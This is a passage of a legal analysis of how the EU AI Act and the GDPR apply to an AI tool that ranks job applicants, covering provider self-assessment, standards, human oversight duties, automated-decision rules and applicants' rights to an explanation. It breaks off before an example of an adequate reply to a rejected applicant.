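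An employer could reasonably keep the full log entry until the period for claims has passed, with names stored separately from scores, and suspend deletion for any applicant who complains. After that, it could keep only totals, such as how many women and men scored 70 or more in each round. These would still help an audit of the tool, although they could not explain an individual score. Logging only what Article 12(2) requires would reduce the privacy risk further, but it would probably remove the fields on the recruiter's behaviour.

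### The provider assesses itself

Before an employment system such as the ranking tool goes on sale, its provider must check that it complies, using a procedure called internal control that involves no outside body. The provider, here the software firm, verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical file to see whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match the file. The firm then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool, steps listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

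Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, have a role elsewhere in the Act, but recital 43 of the 2026 amendment limits their role among the Annex III uses to biometric systems.

The main argument for self-assessment is practical. According to Recital 125 of the Act, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, whereas the risks here are of a different kind. A body that tests lifts, for example, has no obvious method for deciding whether a hiring model treats older applicants fairly. The firm also knows its data and model better than an outside assessor would, and recruitment software changes so often that waiting for outside approval could delay corrections as well as new features.

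The argument against self-assessment is that the firm is judging a product it wants to sell. Several of the requirements have no numerical threshold, so the firm decides whether a seven-point accuracy gap between men and women is an acceptable risk, and it can pick the metric that makes the gap look smallest. The market cannot easily correct a generous self-assessment, because employers do not normally see the technical file and many will probably mistake the CE marking for an outside certificate.

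Self-assessment is defensible as a starting point, but only if authorities read a fair number of the files. Signed test reports and the ten-year retention period make a false declaration risky, because the provider has to preserve the evidence against itself, but they deter nobody if inspections are rare. Requiring outside assessment would not fully solve the problem either, because assessors paid by the provider have reasons to be lenient. The Commission can extend outside assessment to employment systems by delegated act, without a new law, and the case for doing so will get stronger as assessors gain experience and have standards to test against.

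### How far the standards have got

Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards, but doing so makes self-assessment much safer. A standard brings a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has reached that stage. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption of conformity covers Article 17, so following EN 18286 gives a firm good evidence that its procedures are in order, but not that its ranking tool is accurate or its logs are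 sufficient.

Some vendors may instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate does not give the same presumption. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act.

prEN 18229-1 is the most important standard for the log entry. CEN and CENELEC planned for it to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026) listed it as still a draft on 10 July, with a public consultation open until 20 August. The consultation on the risk management draft, prEN 18228, ran until 30 July. Danish Standards expected consultations on the bias and data quality drafts in September.

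After consultation, a draft standard still has to go through comment processing, a vote, publication and the Commission's review. That review alone took about two and a half months for the quality management standard. The logging standard could therefore be ready before December 2027, but a provider that waits for it may have little time to rebuild its software. The employer in the example should ask for the fields in the table now, because adding them to a contract later will be harder.

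### What it costs, and whether it is too much

When the Commission published its original proposal in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value for the provider. The Commission expected users to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures predate the final text of the Act and all the standards. The burden also varies by provider, because a large vendor can spread the cost of one technical file over thousands of customers, while a start-up may have only three.

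More recent official figures are of little help here. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package that also changes data protection and cookie rules. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that the Commission proposed the package without first carrying out a comprehensive impact assessment.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the 2026 amendment changed little of substance and mainly gave the EU more time. The amendment's text partly supports her view. Small providers can fill in a simpler form, but it must cover the same nine items, and the articles on risk management and logging are unchanged.

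Recital 2 of the amendment accepts that the burden has been heavier than expected, but attributes this instead to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. If that is right, more time is a sensible remedy, because firms that can follow a finished standard will not have to pay lawyers to work out what Article 12 means. The amendment's critics also disagree with each other. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that the EU's deregulation was too slow and digital-rights groups that it went too far.

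A careful developer would do much of the paperwork required for the ranking tool anyway. A firm that cannot say where its training data came from, or how its scores differ between women and men, should not sell a tool that rejects people. Raposo's criticism is stronger for a small firm with a simple points-based model, because the firm needs a quality management system and a full set of documents even though a recruiter could check the model by hand. The criticism is weakest for logging, because the Act requires so little detail that a provider could arguably comply without recording whether anyone had opened the rejected applicant's CV.

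## What the Act requires of human oversight

The recruiter in the log entry rejected 362 people in four minutes and never opened the CV of the applicant who scored 62. The AI Act requires more than this level of human involvement. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 26(2), as the consolidated text on Eduverse shows.

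Article 14(2) requires oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For the ranking tool, that mostly means catching unfair scores that the provider's testing missed. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, so a tool that emails rejections by itself needs stricter oversight than one that only sorts a list. The provider can build a measure into the software, specify one for the employer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could block a rejection until someone has opened the application, or the provider could instruct the employer to review a sample of rejections every week.

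### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission online edition). The provider has to make these possible, and the employer has to find people who can do them. The Act doesn't prescribe particular features, so the measures below for the ranking tool are only examples.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. Suppose the ranking tool misreads CVs with two columns, and 30 applicants who used the same two-column template all score below 20. A recruiter who looked at one application at a time would probably conclude that these were weak applicants. The software firm could mention this flaw in the instructions and give the recruiter a chart of all the scores, in which the cluster would stand out. The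 employer would have to train the recruiter to recognise an abnormal chart.

The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. Recruiters could see the CV before the score. The employer could cover automation bias in training and set workloads that leave recruiters time to disagree with the tool.

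The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A recruiter might easily misread a score of 62 as a 62% chance that the candidate will do the job well, when it measures how closely the CV resembles those of people whom earlier recruiters invited to interview. The firm could explain the scale and list the factors that lowered the score. The employer needs a recruiter who knows the job well enough to judge those factors, for instance whether a 14-month employment gap matters for an accounts clerk.

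In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The system's provider could include a button that moves an applicant onto the shortlist and a delay before rejections go out, but the employer has to give the overseer the authority to intervene. A recruiter has little authority if they must justify every override to a manager but can accept any score without comment.

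Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a ranking tool, that presumably means that no further rejections go out and that the applications remain available for manual review. The employer has to plan for that review, because a recruiter will hesitate to stop the tool if nobody has time to read 400 applications. Article 26(5) also requires the employer to act if it has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, including to fundamental rights. It must then suspend the tool and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

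The Act does not define "necessary support", but it surely includes time. A recruiter would need about 18 hours to read all 362 rejected applications at three minutes each, or about five hours to read the 59 closest to the cutoff and a random 40 of the others. Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the shorter review could well be enough, though four minutes probably would not be.

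### Automation bias as a legal concept

Unusually for a law on product design, the Act names a psychological error, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. It singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes most hiring tools. The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, and need not show that they resist it. On a literal reading, an on-screen warning might be enough, though whether such warnings change behaviour is an empirical question.

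The duty to address automation bias also falls on the provider, although the employer may cause much of the problem. A software firm cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 applications to review in an afternoon. Article 26(2) partly addresses this by requiring employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

Proving a breach would also be difficult. If a recruiter agrees with the tool 362 times in a row, the recruiter may be relying on it too much, or the tool may be right. An inspector could tell the difference only by having someone assess a sample of the applications without seeing the scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess. It is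 harder for an inspector to check that a recruiter is "aware" of something than to check that a stop button works.

The Act's provision on automation bias covers only excessive reliance on a tool's output. A recruiter who distrusts the tool and overrides sound scores on a hunch can treat applicants just as unfairly.

### What the instructions for use must contain

Most of what an overseer knows about the tool will come from the provider. Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret and instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table lists most of what the instructions must contain, again with invented details for the ranking tool.

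| The instructions must cover | Example | How it helps the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranking applicants for office jobs | The recruiter does not use the tool for warehouse jobs |
| Accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | Agrees with past recruiters in 84% of test cases, but in fewer if the CV is a translation | The recruiter reads translated CVs without the score |
| Circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights | A strict cutoff may exclude people returning from parental leave | The recruiter opens low-scoring applications that show a gap |
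| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | 86% agreement for men, 79% for women | An HR analyst compares women's and men's results |
| Input data, "when appropriate" | Text files only, no scanned pages | The recruiter spots unsuitable files |
| Capacity to explain the output, and information for interpreting it, "where applicable" | What the scale means, and how reliable the listed factors are | The recruiter can judge what 62 means |
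| Human oversight measures | How to override a score and pause the ranking | The recruiter can intervene |
| Changes planned in advance | Retraining every quarter | The recruiter does not compare scores from different versions |

The instructions must also give the provider's contact details, the hardware and maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, a description of how to collect and interpret the logs.

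The qualifiers leave the provider some discretion. Its technical file will contain the tool's accuracy figures for women and men, but the employer does not normally see that file, and the provider might argue that passing the figures on is not "appropriate". That argument would be weak for a hiring tool, because an employer can hardly watch for unequal treatment without those figures.

Much of the explainability the Act requires is meant to support human oversight. Article 13 ties the required transparency to the duties of providers and deployers, which include assigning competent overseers. Its list of oversight measures includes technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's output. Recital 72 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are.

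This purpose gives a rough test of how much explanation is enough. A recruiter deciding whether to override a score of 62 needs to know that the employment gap counted against the applicant, and roughly how much, but does not need the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The explanation must also be faithful to how the system produced the score. Otherwise, the recruiter may consider the gap carefully, decide that it is irrelevant and still miss the real problem.

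The Commission's AI Office planned to produce guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk AI systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These may give providers more precise guidance.

### Two rules that people confuse

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee an AI hiring system, but it does not require a person to make or confirm each decision. The Act is often read as requiring this. For example, in August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported that an AI system would not be allowed to make a final hiring decision without a qualified human.

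Article 14(5) supports this narrower reading. It forbids deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators could evidently have required human confirmation for hiring too, but they did not.

The restriction on leaving decisions to a machine comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. Under that article, people have a right not to have software alone, for instance by profiling them, make a decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital of the GDPR gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

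| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Whether competent people can monitor, override and stop the system | Whether a machine alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone |
| Which systems | High-risk AI systems | Any automated processing of personal data that leads to such a decision |
| Who must comply | The provider and the employer | The controller, meaning whoever determines why and how to process the data, usually the employer |
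| Fully automated rejection | Not banned as such | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| Since when | From 2 December 2027, with an exemption for older systems whose design does not change significantly | Since May 2018, regardless of the system's age |

An employer can comply with the AI Act's oversight requirements and still break the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, or the reverse. Suppose the ranking tool automatically rejects everyone who scores under 70, while a trained overseer checks samples, reverses mistakes and can stop the tool at any time. That might satisfy the AI Act, but the rejections that nobody checks are still solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Now suppose a recruiter reads all 400 applications carefully and treats the score as one factor among several, but has had no training on the tool. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply, but the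 employer would breach Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

### When a score is itself the decision

Since the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it is much riskier for an employer to try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter click "reject". The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed this score to lenders. OQ, whose loan application had failed, wanted to know more about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. A court in Wiesbaden therefore asked whether producing the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR’s ‘Automated Decision-Making’ Rules*).

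The CJEU held that producing the credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If only the bank's refusal counted, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them, and the applicant would lose its protection. The court also noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the company producing the score must therefore comply with Article 22, as must the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

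The applicant who scored 62 has a strong argument under the SCHUFA judgment. The tool produced the score automatically from personal data, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The employer rejected everyone below 70, a closer link between score and outcome than the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. The recruiter's click does little to help the employer, because the score itself can be the decision. The recruiter's actions matter mainly as evidence of how strongly the employer relied on the score. If the log showed that the recruiter regularly opened low-scoring applications and invited some of those applicants, the applicant's argument would be much weaker.

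SCHUFA ran its own scoring business and sent the results to independent banks. If the software firm instead processes applications only on the employer's instructions, the employer is probably the controller for both the scoring and the rejection, so Article 22 of the GDPR binds the employer. A firm that kept its own database of candidates and sold their scores to many employers would look more like SCHUFA.

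It is also unclear how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. An employer that uses the score only to decide which applications to read first probably does not draw strongly on it, provided it also reads the rest. With 400 applicants and two vacancies, though, a recruiter may find enough good candidates near the top and never read the lower-ranked applications.

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications. That is difficult to argue for an employer that receives 400. Consent is a doubtful basis too, because applicants can hardly refuse. In the same guidelines, the authorities require human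 involvement to be more than token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employer that takes Article 26(2) seriously would therefore go some way towards taking its decisions out of Article 22, provided that its overseers actually consider the individual applications.

### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 had not changed by early December 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package on data rules. This package is separate from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, although people call both the Digital Omnibus.

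EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 of the GDPR would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would have weakened the argument that an employer doesn't need automated decisions for 400 applications because a person could read them.

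The first compromise text from member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not mention Article 22 among the position's main points. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that.

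The change to Article 22 could therefore still return, and other parts of the package also matter to workers. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

### What makes oversight effective

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system but does not define the word. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes a definition under which overseers are effective only if they have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

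The AI Act covers causal power fairly well, through the abilities to override and stop the system and the employer's duty to give overseers authority. It also covers access to facts, through Article 13 and training. It does less for self-control, mainly through the provision on automation bias, and almost nothing for intentions. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly could have all five abilities from Article 14 but little wish to use them.

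*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a framework that organisations can fill in. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides the work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether the overseer is able and willing to act, and whether the action is feasible given the effort, cost and risk. The recruiter in the example fails at monitoring, because the information was available in the CV but nobody opened it.

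Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often needs several layers, and they show why with a hypothetical hiring case in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, which the developer trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower their ratings.

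A hiring manager oversees individual cases. A warning tool shows the manager the sound quality and the rate of transcription errors, and the manager can ignore a rating and assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors a dashboard of performance and fairness measures, and can stop the rating module if the results for some group show a problem. Compliance officers judge whether the problems the others report are fairness issues, and can also stop the module.

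This division of labour makes sense because the people involved can notice different problems. The manager can notice that one applicant's transcript is nonsense, but cannot tell from single cases that non-native speakers get lower ratings in general. Likewise, reading the CV of the applicant who scored 62 would not show even a conscientious recruiter that the ranking tool marks women down. An employer that assigns only recruiters to oversight is therefore likely to miss discrimination, however carefully the recruiters work.

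Adding overseers can also lead each one to assume that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffuse responsibility between two formally designated overseers when they applied their template to the hiring case. Their hiring manager also has a conflict of interest, because the same person must finish the selection quickly and check whether the tool treats people fairly.

The framework is a sensible planning tool, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to test whether it was practical, but did not measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors. They acknowledge that effective oversight may not be feasible in some settings. This is a problem for Article 14, which rests on the assumption that a provider can always design a high-risk system for effective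 oversight.

### Who carries the blame

The AI Act places oversight duties on the provider and the employer, not on the recruiter personally. If the recruiter spent four minutes on 362 people because a manager wanted the shortlist before lunch, the employer failed to give the necessary support, even though the log identifies the reviewer as "Recruiter 07".

In practice, the recruiter may still take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can shift responsibility for failures onto individual overseers, who become scapegoats. They cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

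Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if morally responsible for what happens, and that responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. By this account, a recruiter who has no time to read applications, or no authority to change the result, can neither oversee the system effectively nor be blamed for the outcome. An employer therefore cannot consistently say that it had no time to give its recruiters and also blame them for not reading the applications.

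A fair division of blame would depend on what went wrong:

- If the software only lets the recruiter reject people in bulk and hides their CVs, the software firm has probably breached Article 14.
- If the firm told customers to review a sample of rejections and the employer did not bother, the employer has breached its duty to follow the instructions.
- If the recruiter had the training, the time and the authority and still rejected everyone unread, it is reasonable for the employer to hold the recruiter accountable internally. The employer still has to answer to the applicant for discrimination or a breach of the GDPR.

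McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop "needs a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. For the employer in the example, oversight would take roughly five hours of a recruiter's time per round, plus training. That is a small expense compared with a discrimination claim, but it cancels part of the saving that probably led the employer to buy the tool.

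Providers have an incentive to shift blame to their customers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could therefore protect itself by telling recruiters to review every application in full, knowing that few would. But Article 14(3) requires measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and that instruction would be hard to defend if the provider had advertised a shortlist in five minutes.

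## Explanations owed to candidates and workers

The recruiter who oversees a ranking tool gets instructions, training and perhaps a list of the factors behind each score, but a rejected applicant gets only the rejection. EU law gives the applicant two main ways to learn more: a new right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, and an older right in the GDPR, which the Court of Justice interpreted broadly in 2025. People who work through online platforms have stronger rights in law, though perhaps not in practice. Employers also have to tell people when they use such software, because people who don't know it was involved can't use these rights.

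### Telling people that a system is in use

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The retailer with the shift scheduler, for instance, must do this before the software starts ranking anyone. Candidates are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) covers them by requiring deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The employer with 400 applicants must therefore tell all of them about the ranking tool, even if a recruiter has the final say.

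Neither provision specifies the content of the notice, but under recital 93 it should cover the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Article 26(11) also does not specify when to give the notice. The application form is the obvious place, because applicants who know that software will read their CVs can avoid a two-column layout or ask for a different procedure because of a disability, and a notice sent after a rejection comes too late for either.

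Both provisions require only information, so workers cannot use them to stop a system. National law sometimes gives workers more power. BDA's *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from Germany's confederation of employers, points out that the Act leaves the rights of German works councils intact. These elected bodies have a say over technology that can monitor staff and over guidelines for selecting staff, and they can call in an expert.

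The two notice duties start on 2 December 2027. But the GDPR already requires employers to tell people, without being asked, about decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If the employer lets the tool reject everyone who scores under 70, it should already be telling applicants so.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

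The 2026 amendment left the right to an explanation unchanged, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86* shows. The right belongs to a person subject to a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The output does not have to be the sole basis for the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer can therefore owe an explanation even if a recruiter read every application and weighed the score against other factors. If the recruiter drew up the shortlist before looking at the scores, though, the decision would hardly be based on the output.

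The applicant has to ask the deployer for an explanation, and the deployer is not always the employer. If a recruitment agency runs the tool and sends the employer ten names that don't include the applicant, the agency made that decision and has to explain it. The software firm has no duty to the applicant under Article 86.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". A dismissal has legal effects, and losing the chance of a job is significant. One unpopular shift probably does not meet this test, but a scheduler that reduces a worker's variable pay by keeping them at the bottom of the list for months probably does.

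The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" make this part of the test largely subjective. The applicant can ask for an explanation without first showing that the tool discriminates, which they often could not do, and the employer cannot refuse by insisting that the tool is fair.

The employer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure. For the ranking tool, this means explaining that the software scored every CV, that the employer set a cutoff of 70, and what the recruiter did with the result. The employer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". This phrase is better read as requiring the considerations that carried the most weight, such as the employment gap. Citing only a score below 70 would leave the applicant with nothing to correct or dispute, which is hard to reconcile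 with the requirement that explanations be "clear and meaningful". The main elements can include a person's reasons as well as the factors behind the score. If a recruiter rejected someone partly because of a weak cover letter, that is a main element even if the tool never processed the letter.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a demanding standard, under which the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

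Two further paragraphs of Article 86 limit the right. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. This criticism is less convincing in employment, where most tools that evaluate candidates are high-risk and many employers keep a recruiter involved in the decision. The GDPR right is less likely to apply the more seriously the recruiter takes that role, which increases the applicant's need for Article 86.

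Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Article 86 does not set a deadline for the answer or require it to be in writing. Article 99(4), which lists breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, does not include Article 86, so any penalty depends on national law. An applicant who gets no answer can complain to the market surveillance authority or try to bring a claim in a national court. In August 2026, BDA told its members that Germany had no penalties under the Act yet, but that breaches could support damages claims if someone suffered harm.

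### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Before the amendment, the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the start date for Article 86 as 2 August 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the high-risk duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August 2026.

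Lawyers have written little about this point, and their general summaries of the amendment differ. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise describes the change as a postponement of individual duties and certain categories of system. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. The law firm SZA describes the postponement more broadly, as one of the rules on high-risk systems for companies that provide or deploy them. That description would include Article 86, which DFN's *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (2026), a set of legal slides from March, groups with Articles 26 and 27 as a duty of those who deploy high-risk AI.

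Guidance for employers from August 2026 did not treat the right to an explanation under Article 86 as something new to prepare for. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) presented the Article 50 transparency rules as the ones that had just started to apply, and BDA's list of employers' duties leaves out Article 86.

The literal argument for an early start runs into a problem because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Until December 2027, the right arguably has no systems to cover.

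Employment tools are arguably high-risk already, because Annex III lists them whatever the start date of Article 6. If so, they fall under the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with its changes marked. The article exempts systems on the market before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly from that date on. That date is still in the future, so no tool in use today can have lost the exemption. So either no employment tool is high-risk yet, or the ones that are high-risk are exempt.

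The applicant therefore very probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, though no court has ruled on this and a judge might give more weight to the article's plain start date. An employer that receives a request today would still be unwise to refuse it on timing grounds, because the GDPR may require much the same answer. The exemption for older, unchanged tools will continue after that date, so people an employer rejects using one will still have no right under Article 86.

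### What counts as an explanation under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Since the SCHUFA judgment, such a decision can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that SCHUFA did not settle how much information is enough. The CJEU settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

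A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more since. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

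The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because the right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company with a complicated system must still find a simple way to say which data it used and how they led to the result.

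The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For the ranking tool, the employer could tell the applicant what the score would have been without the employment gap.

The words "actually applied" matter at least as much as the call for simplicity. An employer that gave a clear and plausible reason that had little to do with the score would still be in breach, but the applicant would rarely notice. CK had an unusual clue, because the score she received contradicted the refusal. Although the formula is useless as an explanation to the applicant, an expert or an authority could therefore still use it to check whether the simple explanation is true.

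Explaining a decision is much easier for an employer that uses a points sheet than for one that uses a neural network. The sheet is not a complex formula, and with the applicant's own points filled in, it would probably be an adequate explanation with little change. A neural network requires a post-hoc explanation and some assurance that the explanation is faithful to the model.

| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
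|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them | Those that software makes alone, which can include a decisive score |
| Who must answer | The deployer | The controller, usually the employer |
| What the person gets | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
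| Time to answer | Not specified | One month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests |
| Older tools | Exempt unless the design changes significantly, with a 2030 deadline for public authorities | Covered |

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information when disclosure would compromise such a secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The authority or court may decide that the person should see only part of the information, but it should not let the company withhold everything.

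An employer therefore cannot refuse to explain a score on the grounds that the calculation belongs to its supplier. The employer may not have access to the model, but it still has its duty as controller, so its contract should oblige the software firm to supply the reasons for individual scores and to cooperate with an authority. Explanations should usually conflict little with trade secrecy, because telling one applicant about one employment gap reveals hardly anything about a large neural network. A competitor might learn more if all 362 rejected applicants compared their letters, but an authority could take that risk into account.

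The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. The Austrian expert had wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check her own. The court left the authority or national court to decide how much information involving other people CK should see, and did not say that she was entitled to the list. An applicant who suspects that the tool favours men may therefore be able to have someone examine the other 399 scores, but cannot depend on it.

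### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the applicant writes to the employer in spring 2028, when Article 86 applies and the tool is not exempt. The employer could send this reply, which is inadequate:

> Thank you for your interest in our company. We use an advanced AI system to help our recruiters treat all applicants consistently. It gives balanced weight to qualifications, experience and other relevant factors. Your score of 62 was not high enough for this vacancy. The exact calculation is a trade secret of our software supplier. A member of our recruitment team made the final decision. We wish you every success in your career.

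Nothing in the letter would help the applicant contest the rejection. It does not say which data counted, what the score measures or what score the applicant needed. Its "balanced weight" is close to the "equal weighting" that Dun & Bradstreet offered CK. The letter uses the trade secret as a reason to stop explaining. The sentence about the recruitment team is the worst part, because it is literally true but suggests that someone considered the application, when the recruiter never opened this CV.

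An adequate reply would look more like this:

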